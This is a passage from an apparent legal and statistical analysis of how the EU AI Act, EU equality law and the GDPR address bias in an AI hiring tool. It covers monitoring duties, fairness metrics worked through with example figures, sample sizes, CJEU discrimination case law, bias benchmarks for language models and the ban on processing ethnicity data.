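*Article 15* requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. The recruiter could, for example, invite some applicants at random and use their results to check the ranking. The rule clearly covers a model that updates itself after every hiring round, but probably not one that stays fixed for a year until its developers retrain it, at least on a literal reading.

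Article 10 covers much of this gap. Point (f) requires particular attention to cases where outputs influence future inputs, and it applies to the new training set when the company retrains the model. Neither rule deals well with a feedback loop that works without retraining. If members of group B hear that the company rarely invites people like them, the best qualified may stop applying. A fixed model will then assess a different population from the one it was tested on, and only monitoring would reveal the change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) discusses such changes in the data as a problem of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change.

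### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still meets the high-risk requirements, including those on data, risk and feedback loops. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider must follow a written plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027.

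The article does not mention bias or require results by group. But if a provider released a hiring model because it met a threshold for group differences, the provider cannot show continued compliance by monitoring only overall accuracy. Monitoring group differences is difficult in practice because the provider's customers hold the applicants' data and may not know the applicants' ethnicity either.

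A provider that finds its system no longer complies with the Act must correct, withdraw or disable it. The provider must also report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, normally within 15 days of learning of it. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so the definition seems to cover a fault in the ranking model that leads the company to discriminate unlawfully.

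### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it operates. To the extent that they control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This rule makes more sense for the input data as a whole than for a single input, such as one applicant's CV, which can hardly be representative. An employer that used a tool designed for experienced engineers to rank school leavers would breach the rule, and the tool's error rates for each group would no longer be reliable.

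Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk, including to fundamental rights, must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists this among their main duties. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, as the European Commission's copy of *Article 26* confirms. They must also tell job applicants that such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

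None of this explicitly requires the deployer to test for bias. The deployer monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the duty is only as precise as those instructions. If the instructions call for comparing invitation rates for men and women every quarter, the employer must do so. If they only recommend regular review, an employer could monitor the system for years without comparing groups. The new Article 4a allows deployers to use sensitive data to detect bias but expressly does not oblige them to detect it. The GDPR's duties still apply, however.

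Human oversight is a weak substitute for such comparisons. Deman describes a study of 30 physicians in which incorrect automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among those with fellowship training, and from 86% to 27% among the others. Recruiters who see a score before reading a CV may be similarly influenced.

A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. An employer that retrains a purchased model on its own hiring decisions may therefore become a provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

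Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, but only from certain deployers:

- public bodies, such as a city council that ranks applicants for its own jobs
- private organisations that provide public services, such as a private hospital
- anyone who uses a high-risk system to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

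The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the oversight arrangements, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints. The deployer must notify the authority of the results. The recruiter, an ordinary private company, does not have to do this assessment, although it needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Since the July 2026 amendment, a deployer that must do both may reuse relevant parts of the GDPR assessment.

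### Explanations and access for equality bodies

Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers nearly all the listed high-risk uses, but only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it also covers decisions in which a human had a real part, so a rejected applicant could demand an explanation even if a recruiter read her file. Like an explanation under the GDPR, it would not tell her how the model treats her group as a whole. Deman adds that the deployer may know little about a model that someone else designed.

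Article 77 gives stronger powers to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies with that role. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), these bodies now request documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the body may ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. When bias is suspected, such a test could be more useful than any explanation because it can compare many applicants.

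### Providers of general-purpose models

The recruiter might build its tool on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Annex XI requires the model's provider to document its training, testing and validation data, including, where applicable, "methods to detect identifiable biases". The provider does not have to report differences between groups or show that the data are representative. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

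The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and national authorities can request this file, but the recruiter cannot. Annex XII, the separate list of information for companies that build on such models, does not mention bias. The recruiter must agree in writing with its supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act, and should include bias tests in that agreement. The recruiter remains responsible for the finished hiring tool.

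### Dates, fines and missing standards

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

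The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 9 to 15, 26 and 27. Articles 72, 77 and 86 are in a different chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Articles 72 and 86 will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If the recruiter starts using its model before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules will not apply to it. A vendor may also sell more copies of an unchanged system after that date. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. If it does not, a company could keep using an old, biased design and retrain it every year. The GDPR and equality law would still apply.

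Providers that breach their main obligations and deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. These fines do not apply to breaches of Articles 27 and 86, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment or refusing an explanation depends largely on national law.

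Technical standards should eventually give providers more precise instructions. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Following a draft gives no such presumption. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on standards for managing bias (prEN 18283) and for the quality and governance of data sets (prEN 18284). Lawmakers cited the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements in July 2026. Standards could specify, for example, how to calculate an adequate sample for a small group, but they cannot determine whether a difference in hiring rates is legally justified.

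### Whether the Act reaches bias in use

Deman argues that the Act is better at preventing bias before release than at dealing with it afterwards. The wording of Article 10 supports this, because its duties apply to data sets, and the Act defines testing data as data for confirming a system's performance before release. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu recognises that biases can also arise when systems operate "in real world settings", but a recital cannot extend the article's duties.

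Under Articles 9, 15 and 72, the provider's duties continue after initial testing. If the recruiter's model passes every test in 2028 but begins to disadvantage older applicants in 2030 because job titles have changed, the provider should detect this through monitoring, treat it as a known risk and correct it. Meding likewise finds that the Act covers both the data going into high-risk systems and the monitoring of their output, but that its rules are sometimes inconsistent and may be technically hard to implement. Deman herself accepts that the Act addresses feedback loops and people's over-reliance on automated output.

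The AI Act partly addresses what she calls "emergent bias", which arises when several AI systems interact, although she maintains that no provision does. Article 72 requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems, and the European Commission's copy of *Recital 155* extends this to other devices and software. Article 15 also requires resilience against errors that arise from interaction with other systems.

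Yet these rules may achieve little when the systems come from different vendors. An employer might use one tool to target job advertisements, another to rank CVs and a third to score video interviews. If each tool selects members of a minority at 90% of the rate for everyone else, each vendor may consider its own result acceptable. Over the three stages, the minority's rate falls to about 73% of everyone else's. Only the employer sees the whole process, and the Act does not clearly require it to compare groups, so the deployer's duties are the weakest part of the Act's coverage of bias in use.

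Discrimination remains a matter for equality law, as Deman concludes, but the documentation the Act requires on group accuracy and discriminatory impacts could help claimants, who must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. However, the Act lets only authorities demand this documentation. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A rejected applicant who wants the recruiter's test results will have to rely on national disclosure rules or persuade an equality body to take up the case.

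## Measuring bias, and what counts as discrimination in law

The test results that a rejected applicant might ask for can be calculated from a few counts for each group. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to the recruiter in one round, 800 from the ethnic majority and 200 from a minority, and that the company invites everyone the model selects to an interview. Suppose also that the company lawfully knows each applicant's group, and that experienced staff have judged who is qualified without seeing the ranking.

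| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 90 |
| Selected applicants | 400 | 70 |
| Selected and qualified | 360 | 63 |
| Selected but unqualified | 40 | 7 |

### Why the metrics disagree

Most fairness metrics for a yes-or-no decision compare one or more of these four rates:

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model selects. It is 50% for the majority and 35% for the minority.
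- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects, here 72% and 70%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects, here 13.3% and 6.4%.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. It is 90% in both groups.

The model appears to strongly favour the majority if we look only at selection rates. But precision is the same for both groups, and the true positive rates are nearly equal. The false positive rates again favour the majority, since its unqualified applicants are twice as likely to get an interview as unqualified minority applicants.

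A better model would not usually remove this disagreement, because it comes from a difference in base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is qualified: 62.5% of the majority and 45% of the minority. If a group has N applicants, the model selects TPR × p × N qualified people from it. Precision fixes how many unqualified people come with them. At 90% precision there is one for every nine qualified people, a ratio of (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by all (1 − p) × N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

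FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1.667 × 0.111 × 0.72, or 13.3%, for the majority and 0.818 × 0.111 × 0.70, or 6.4%, for the minority. If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model selects only qualified people or only unqualified ones. Meding credits proofs of such conflicts between measures to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues.

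The company can choose which rates to equalise, but each choice leaves others unequal. To match the majority's true and false positive rates, it would have to select about 65 qualified and 15 unqualified people from the minority, and precision for that group would fall to about 82%. To select half of each group while keeping precision at 90%, it would have to select all 90 qualified minority applicants, but it would miss 28% of the qualified people in the majority.

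Nearly all of the gap in selection rates comes from the base rates. If the model selected 72% of qualified minority applicants at the same precision, its selection rate for the minority would rise only from 35% to 36%. The results therefore depend heavily on who counts as qualified. Suppose that the staff underrated minority applicants and that 125 of the 200 were really qualified, the same share as in the majority. The model would then have looked even-handed because it reproduced the staff's mistake. Its actual true positive rate for the minority would be between 50% and 56%, depending on how many of the seven selected applicants whom the staff had judged unqualified were in fact qualified.

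*Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem using a distinction from legal scholarship. "Bias-preserving" metrics compare error rates and take the recorded answers as given, while "bias-transforming" metrics, such as selection rates, compare decision rates and do not treat the existing state of affairs as neutral. The company can calculate selection rates without judging who is qualified. It can also calculate them for its managers' past decisions, which is useful when it examines its training data under Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act. However, a gap in selection rates may simply reflect the skills that the job requires, as with the Polish and German interpreters.

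### How many people a test needs

Another 1,000 applicants would have produced somewhat different figures even if the model treated both groups in the same way. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. For a difference between two selection rates, r₁ and r₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is:

√( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

For the recruiter, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is about 3.9 standard errors. If the model's true selection rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 10,000 rounds. If only 20 members of the minority had applied and the model had selected seven, the rate would still be 35% and the gap still 15 points, but the standard error would rise to 10.8 points and the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would then produce a gap that large about one time in six.

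A rule that flags every gap above ten points would treat the two cases alike. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, criticises the common use of fixed thresholds for ignoring sampling error. According to Ferrara, such thresholds often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real differences between large ones. The paper instead proposes a standard significance test for large groups and, for small ones, a Bayesian calculation of the range of plausible rates. A simple version of that calculation for seven selections out of 20 gives a range from about 18% to 57%, which includes the majority's 50%. Ferrara also describes a "no-power zone", in which a group is too small for the test to detect a disparity of a given size.

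Records of more majority applicants would hardly help. With 20 minority applicants, the gap would remain at 1.4 standard errors even if a million people from the majority had applied. The recruiter needs data about the smaller group, and the amount depends on the gap it wants to detect. With 800 majority applicants, a 15-point gap reaches two standard errors once there are about 43 minority applicants. For a five-point gap, about 800 are needed, and even then a true gap of that size would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Adding noise to protect privacy further increases the number of minority applicants needed.

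A result that shows little bias can be as uncertain as one that shows a lot. The true positive rates of 72% and 70% are almost equal, but the minority rate is based on only 90 qualified applicants. The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about 8 points in the minority's favour to 12 points against it. The recruiter has found no evidence that its model overlooks qualified minority applicants, but its sample was too small to detect a moderate difference.

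The problem gets worse when characteristics intersect. If the company divides its 200 minority applicants by sex and three age bands, the six groups average 33 people each. If it also separates disabled applicants, some groups will contain only a handful. A model could disadvantage minority women over 50 even if its results for women, for older people and for the minority as a whole looked acceptable, and one hiring round would rarely be enough to prove it. A test that covers such groups therefore needs several sensitive facts about each person, and many more people. The company can pool several rounds if the model and the type of job have stayed much the same.

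### Who is compared with whom

A statistically reliable gap between groups is evidence, but a court still has to decide whether it amounts to indirect discrimination. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest a particular disadvantage for her group, the company has to disprove that disadvantage or justify its practice.

EU law does not specify how to choose the groups for this comparison. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the case law and found that courts decide this case by case. In *Jyske Finans*, a man challenged a lender's demand for extra identification from car-loan applicants born outside certain countries. The CJEU refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth alone. So if the recruiter's records contain only countries of birth, a gap between people born in the country and those born abroad would not by itself prove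 ethnic discrimination. The statistics also have to cover the same population as the rule. The CJEU has rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany.

A ranking model affects everyone who applies, so the natural comparison is between all majority applicants and all minority applicants, with selection rates of 50% and 35%. The company would rather compare only qualified applicants, whose rates are 72% and 70%, and could argue that unqualified people are not in a comparable situation. That argument assumes the company's idea of "qualified" is sound. Under the law, the company can prove this when it justifies its practice, but a court that accepted the narrower comparison at the outset would relieve it of having to do so.

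People who belong to more than one protected group face a legal obstacle as well as a statistical one. In *Parris*, a pension rule covered civil partners only if the partnership was formed before the employee turned 60, which David Parris had been unable to do. The CJEU held that age and sexual orientation together could not create discrimination if neither did so alone. A minority woman over 50 would therefore have to show a particular disadvantage for women, for older people or for the minority. Wachter and colleagues report criticism of the judgment, and Meding considers it an open question how far the Court recognises intersectional discrimination. A company still has good reason to look for intersectional bias, because a fault that affects one small group may breach the GDPR's fairness principle even if a discrimination claim would fail.

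### How large a disadvantage must be

*Villar Láiz* (2019) concerned Spanish pensions, which were disproportionately low for people who had worked part-time. About 75% of part-time workers were women. The CJEU held that the better approach is to compare the proportions affected within each group. Counting the people affected is not enough, because the result depends on how many men and women work in the country. Among employees, 24.4% of women and 7.4% of men worked part-time. The Court added that the comparison had to focus on the people the rule actually harmed, in this case those who worked less than two-thirds of normal hours.

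The recruiter's result depends on whether counts or proportions are compared. It rejects 400 majority applicants and 130 minority applicants, so most of those rejected belong to the majority. Wachter and colleagues use the term "negative dominance" for a test under which a protected group must make up most of the people disadvantaged, and they find this test implicit in much of the CJEU's language. It caused little trouble in early cases about sex, since men and women are about equally numerous, but it fails badly for ethnic minorities. Even if the recruiter rejected all 200 minority applicants and half of the majority, the minority would make up only a third of those rejected. The approach in *Villar Láiz* avoids this problem by comparing the proportion rejected in each group, which in the original figures is 65% of the minority and 50% of the majority.

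The law is less clear about how large the difference between proportions must be. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez challenged a British rule that denied protection from unfair dismissal to employees with less than two years' service. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The claimants argued that any difference that was more than minimal should be enough, the European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance, and the British government wanted a marked difference. The CJEU instead asked whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men met the condition, and thought that the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. But it added that a smaller gap could also be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. The Court left the national court to assess the figures, according to its own summary, *The Court of Justice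 Clarifies the Concept of Indirect Discrimination* (1999).

The case then returned to the House of Lords, which decided it in *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000). The gap had stayed close to eight points from 1985 to 1990 and had narrowed slightly by 1991, when the women lost their jobs. Three of the five judges found this difference considerable and two did not. They disagreed about how much inequality matters, which a significance test cannot determine. Sampling error was hardly an issue, because the figures covered the whole British workforce.

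Sampling error matters for an employer with a few hundred applicants. According to a CJEU headnote reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, statistics must "cover enough individuals" and must not reflect purely chance or short-term effects. The recruiter's 15-point gap is larger than the one in *Seymour-Smith* and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes from a single round, so a court might want to see whether later rounds show the same pattern.

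*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) lowered the threshold in another respect. An electricity company had put the meters in a mainly Roma district on pylons at a height of six or seven metres, where residents could hardly read them, while meters elsewhere were below two metres. The Bulgarian court asked whether only serious, obvious and particularly significant cases of inequality count as a "particular disadvantage". The CJEU answered that less severe cases also count, as long as the practice particularly disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin. The Court needed no elaborate statistics, since the company placed meters this high only in districts with mainly Roma residents.

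The same judgment also matters for proxies. If the company had raised the meters for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, the practice would be direct discrimination, even though it also affected neighbours who were not Roma. Likewise, a recruiter that marked down applicants from a postcode because its managers associated the district with Roma families could not defend the rule as neutral.

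### Why there is no four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination. The recruiter's ratio is 35/50, or 70%, so it would fail. The ratio in *Seymour-Smith* was 89%, which would pass, although three senior judges found the difference considerable.

EU law sets no fixed ratio for proving indirect discrimination. The directives leave national courts to assess the facts under national law and practice. The CJEU has confirmed that claimants may prove indirect discrimination by any means, so a required ratio would exclude claims that the law allows. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a ban on beards at work, which clearly disadvantages Sikh men even without statistics to show it. Statistics on ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation often do not exist.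 An Advocate General, who advises the Court, warned of a "battle of numbers", and a fixed ratio could favour the side with more money to spend on statistical experts.

Percentages occasionally appear in the case law. The CJEU found a presumption of discrimination in a case where at least 80% of those affected were women, and the Advocate General in *Nolte* thought that 60% would probably be too low. These figures are the share of women among those affected, so they are not comparable with the American ratio, and similar thresholds would be unsuitable for a small minority.

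A fixed ratio can also hide a large difference in failure rates. If 95% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is about 95%, yet the second group fails twice as often. A company may still use a ratio to decide which results to investigate, but a ratio above 80% would not protect it from a claim in the EU.

### Burden of proof and justification

The claimant seldom has the figures. According to Wachter and colleagues, the CJEU has held that employers do not have to release other people's personal data to help a claimant prove her case. But in *CHEZ* the CJEU held that national courts must ensure that a refusal to disclose information does not undermine the Racial Equality Directive, and that they may take such a refusal into account when deciding whether to presume discrimination. The electricity company in that case relied on meter tampering but offered no evidence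 of it, calling it common knowledge. The CJEU treated this as relevant to the presumption and insufficient for a justification.

This weakens the argument that a company is safer if it never measures bias. A test can produce evidence against the company, but a company without figures will struggle to rebut a presumption of discrimination based on other evidence from the claimant, such as a workforce with almost no minority members.

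To justify its model, the recruiter can point to a clearly legitimate aim, finding capable employees. The 90% precision is evidence that the model serves this aim, and the similar true positive rates suggest that qualified people from both groups have similar chances. Error rates are therefore important for justifying the model, although they are a poor starting point for showing a disadvantage. They help the recruiter only if it can defend the staff's judgements about who was qualified.

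Necessity is harder to prove. In *CHEZ*, the national equality body pointed out that other electricity companies had returned their meters to normal height, and the CJEU told the Bulgarian court to examine whether less restrictive measures would work. The recruiter should likewise expect to explain why it did not use a model that found as many good candidates with a smaller gap. In *Villar Láiz*, part-time workers' lower wages had already reduced the amount on which Spain based their pensions, so a further reduction for part-time work went beyond what was necessary. A ranking model could make a similar mistake if it scored an applicant's German test and then deducted points for foreign schooling as a further sign of weak German.

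Even if no alternative is as effective, the harm must be proportionate to the aim, and *CHEZ* requires a strict reading of justification where ethnic origin is concerned. The House of Lords accepted the British government's limited evidence that the two-year rule would encourage hiring because governments have broad discretion in social policy. A private employer should not count on the same leniency. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, said that a government that introduces a measure with an adverse impact must monitor it, and the greater the disparity, the more diligently it must do so. That principle seems at least as reasonable for an employer that can recalculate its figures after every round.

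### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a statistic that would give courts better evidence while leaving the decision to them. Demographic disparity exists when a protected group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people selected. Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as a qualification. It exists when the group's share of rejected people with attribute R (D_R) is greater than its share of selected people with that attribute (A_R).

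Their example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. In a published subset of the data, department A admitted 62% of men and 82% of women, while department F admitted 6% of men and 7% of women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. When the analysts compared applicants to the same department, the apparent bias against women disappeared.

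The recruiter can condition on qualification:

| Applicants compared | Minority share of rejected | Minority share of selected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.5% | 14.9% | 9.6 points |
| Qualified | 16.2% | 14.9% | 1.3 points |
| Unqualified | 28.4% | 14.9% | 13.5 points |

The disparity nearly vanishes among qualified applicants and grows among unqualified ones. A company that reported only the result for qualified applicants would hide that the model gives unqualified applicants from the majority more chances than other unqualified applicants. Averaging the disparity across qualified and unqualified applicants could also hide this.

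The main objection to CDD is that the wrong choice of R can hide discrimination. If the model marks down a postcode where most minority applicants live, comparing only people with the same postcode removes the effect that the test should find. Wachter and colleagues would leave the choice to courts. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues, who applied the measure to three well-known data sets, had no legal or subject experts to choose for them and acknowledge that their choices were arbitrary. They also had to sort continuous values into bands, such as one to three earlier convictions, and different bands could change the result.

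CDD can also blur the legal stages. Treating an attribute as a fair basis for comparison comes close to accepting that it justifies the difference, and the employer has to prove that justification. The safest course is to report the unconditional gap first and then explain each condition separately.

Sample size is a further difficulty because every added condition makes the groups smaller. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that a search through all combinations will make an unbiased system look biased somewhere by chance. If each of 40 comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there will be two false alarms on average. Ferrara describes a method that avoids dividing people into ever smaller groups. It statistically removes the influence of the observed job-relevant features and then tests whether the ranking is still related to the protected characteristic, but someone has to decide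 which features are relevant.

These objections count against using CDD as a pass mark, but its inventors present it as a measure of how large a disparity is, to help a court interpret the facts. For that purpose it is clearly better than the selection rate alone.

### Bias tests for language models

If the recruiter builds its tool on a large language model, it may find published bias scores for that model. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the AI Act's requirements into tests that produce such scores. They use "bias" for stereotyped representations of groups, such as associating a group with crime, and "fairness" for discriminatory effects when the model contributes to decisions about people. The Act's preamble mentions the two together.

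They also propose tests of training data for the duties under Article 10 and Annex XI. One calculates the average toxicity of the sentences, and another measures whether the words around terms for particular groups are positive or negative. Outsiders can rarely run these tests, since most developers do not release their training data. The questions put to a finished model are easier to repeat. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them committed a theft, without giving enough information to tell. A model that keeps naming the person from the stereotyped group gets a poor score.

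Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 prominent models and found that almost all performed poorly in the category of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. They suggest that developers had put capabilities ahead of other concerns. The models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how a model bought now would perform.

Even with newer scores, a model's answers to benchmark questions may not predict its decisions about job applicants. A model that has learned to avoid stereotypes in short questions could still rank CVs with foreign names lower when the company tells it to pick the top tenth. The reverse is also possible. Guldimann and colleagues test the model in isolation, whereas a hiring tool adds instructions, a scoring scheme and a cut-off. Meding makes a related point about the Act, that a provider may not know how customers will use its system, so its fairness tests may not fit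 their situation. A good benchmark score is therefore a reason to consider a model, but only weak evidence that a hiring tool built on it treats applicants fairly.

The recruiter would learn more by testing the complete tool on realistic applications. It could submit each of 1,000 CVs twice, changing only the name from one typical of the majority to one typical of the minority. Suppose the decision changes for 40 CVs, with the minority name doing worse in 30 cases and better in 10. The net effect is only two percentage points, but if the name made no systematic difference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 2 of every 1,000 such tests. Paired CVs can reveal such a small effect because everything else about the applicants is identical. Lawyers call a similar technique situation testing, although Wachter and colleagues note that its admissibility as evidence is contested.

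This test detects only whether a tool reacts to names. A tool that ignores names could still mark down every foreign degree, and the company would discover that only by comparing the results of real applicants from each group.

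## Why bias testing runs into the ban on sensitive data

To compare real applicants by ethnic group, the recruiter needs a record or an estimate of each person's ethnicity. Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) applies. Processing includes collecting, storing and calculating, so the recruiter cannot avoid the ban by deleting the data straight after the test. A breach can be fined up to the higher of the GDPR's two maximums.

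The ban is itself partly meant to prevent discrimination. A Council of Europe resolution of 1973 already advised against recording information that might lead to unfair discrimination, as *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* points out (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, the Dutch version of a 2023 article). An employer that does not know which applicants are Roma will find it harder to reject them on purpose, but the ban does not stop a model from disadvantaging them through proxies.

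### Which characteristics are sensitive

The list in Article 9(1) overlaps with the protected characteristics in the equality directives, but the two are not the same:

| Characteristic | Protected by the equality directives | Sensitive under Article 9(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes, in work and training | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, in work and training | Yes |
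| Disability | Yes, in work and training | Mostly, as health data |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes, in work and training | No |
| Political opinions | No, but the EU Charter and some national laws cover them | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | No, but the Charter covers genetic features | Yes |
| Biometric data used to identify a person | No | Yes |
| Nationality | No, but free-movement law protects EU citizens | Not in itself |
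| Poverty | No, but the Charter covers property and social origin | No |

Sex and age are the easiest characteristics to test because the recruiter needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that the applicants' interests do not override. It must still tell applicants about the test and use no more data than it needs. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that, on a broad reading, even sex and age might count as health, genetic or biometric data in some circumstances. For instance, a record that someone has changed their legal sex may reveal medical treatment.

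Recital 35 of the GDPR counts information about a disability as health data, so a note that an applicant is blind is sensitive data. A request for part-time hours may be connected with a disability without revealing it. Health data also go well beyond disability and include, for example, a record of a week off with flu.

Political opinion is only partly protected against discrimination. The CJEU distinguishes it from the "belief" that the Employment Equality Directive protects, but some national laws, such as Dutch equality law, forbid discrimination on political grounds. A Dutch recruiter therefore has a legal reason to check whether its model gives lower scores to people who have worked for a particular party, but it needs sensitive data to do so.

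Nationality is not on the Article 9(1) list, and the Dutch authority dealt with the tax administration's nationality records under the ordinary rules on legal basis and fairness. A company can therefore compare results by nationality more easily than by ethnic origin. That comparison is useful in itself, since free-movement law generally forbids employers to disadvantage workers from other EU countries because of their nationality. But it is a poor substitute for an ethnicity test, because many members of ethnic minorities are citizens of the country they live in. Nationality data may also become sensitive if a company uses it to work out ethnic origin.

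Poverty presents the opposite problem, because a lender can lawfully compare how its model treats people with low and high incomes, but someone the model rejects for being poor has no claim under the directives on that ground alone. The lender should still check how it knows that a person is poor, since a disability allowance also reveals something about the person's health, while housing benefit reveals little except a low income.

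### Whether guessed ethnicity is sensitive data

The recruiter might try to avoid the ban by using software to estimate applicants' ethnicity from their surnames. But Article 9(1) covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an organisation may not infer ethnicity from other data either. Such estimates are also often wrong, which makes the bias test less reliable.

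Two judgments support them. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the state published parts of such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name, even though the register didn't state it. The CJEU held that publishing data from which people can indirectly deduce sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

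*Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned data that Facebook's owner collected about its users' visits to other websites and apps, such as dating services for gay people. The CJEU held that collecting such data and linking them to a user's account counts as processing sensitive data if this can reveal information in an Article 9(1) category. It does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.

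These rulings leave the recruiter with few arguments against the ban. It cannot rely on errors in its estimates, because the ban also covers false information about someone's ethnicity. It can hardly rely on their uncertainty either, since in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the CJEU treated orders for medicines from an online pharmacy as health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customer. A good purpose does not lift the ban. A table of selection rates for groups of 800 and 200 people is not personal data, but the software has to label each applicant by ethnicity before anyone can calculate those rates.

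Read literally, the judgments would make almost every list of names sensitive, and an employer would need an Article 9(2) exception to keep a staff directory. Under one of two narrower readings, whether data are sensitive depends on what the controller does with them. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video surveillance, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive, but Article 9 applies if the operator analyses the footage to deduce sensitive information. The British data protection authority similarly regards surnames as sensitive when an organisation uses them because they indicate ethnicity or religion. *Meta Platforms* is hard to reconcile with a test based purely on purpose, though some limit of this kind seems necessary.

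This reading would not help the recruiter. It exempts a company that stores surnames and ignores ethnicity, but the ban still applies if the company sorts those surnames by ethnicity to test its model for bias.

Under the other narrow reading, data are sensitive only if they reveal a sensitive trait with enough certainty. In *OT*, a partner's name showed a person's sexual orientation almost conclusively, and in *Meta Platforms* the Court left it to the German court to decide whether the data actually revealed anything sensitive. A postcode that indicates a 30% chance that an applicant belongs to a minority might therefore not count as sensitive. The Court has set no threshold, so a company that relies on this argument takes a legal risk. Bias tests need good estimates of who belongs to a minority, and the risk grows as those estimates improve.

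The ban may already cover the recruiter's training data. In *Meta Platforms*, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Among 40,000 old applications, some will surely mention voluntary work at a mosque or a post in a trade union.

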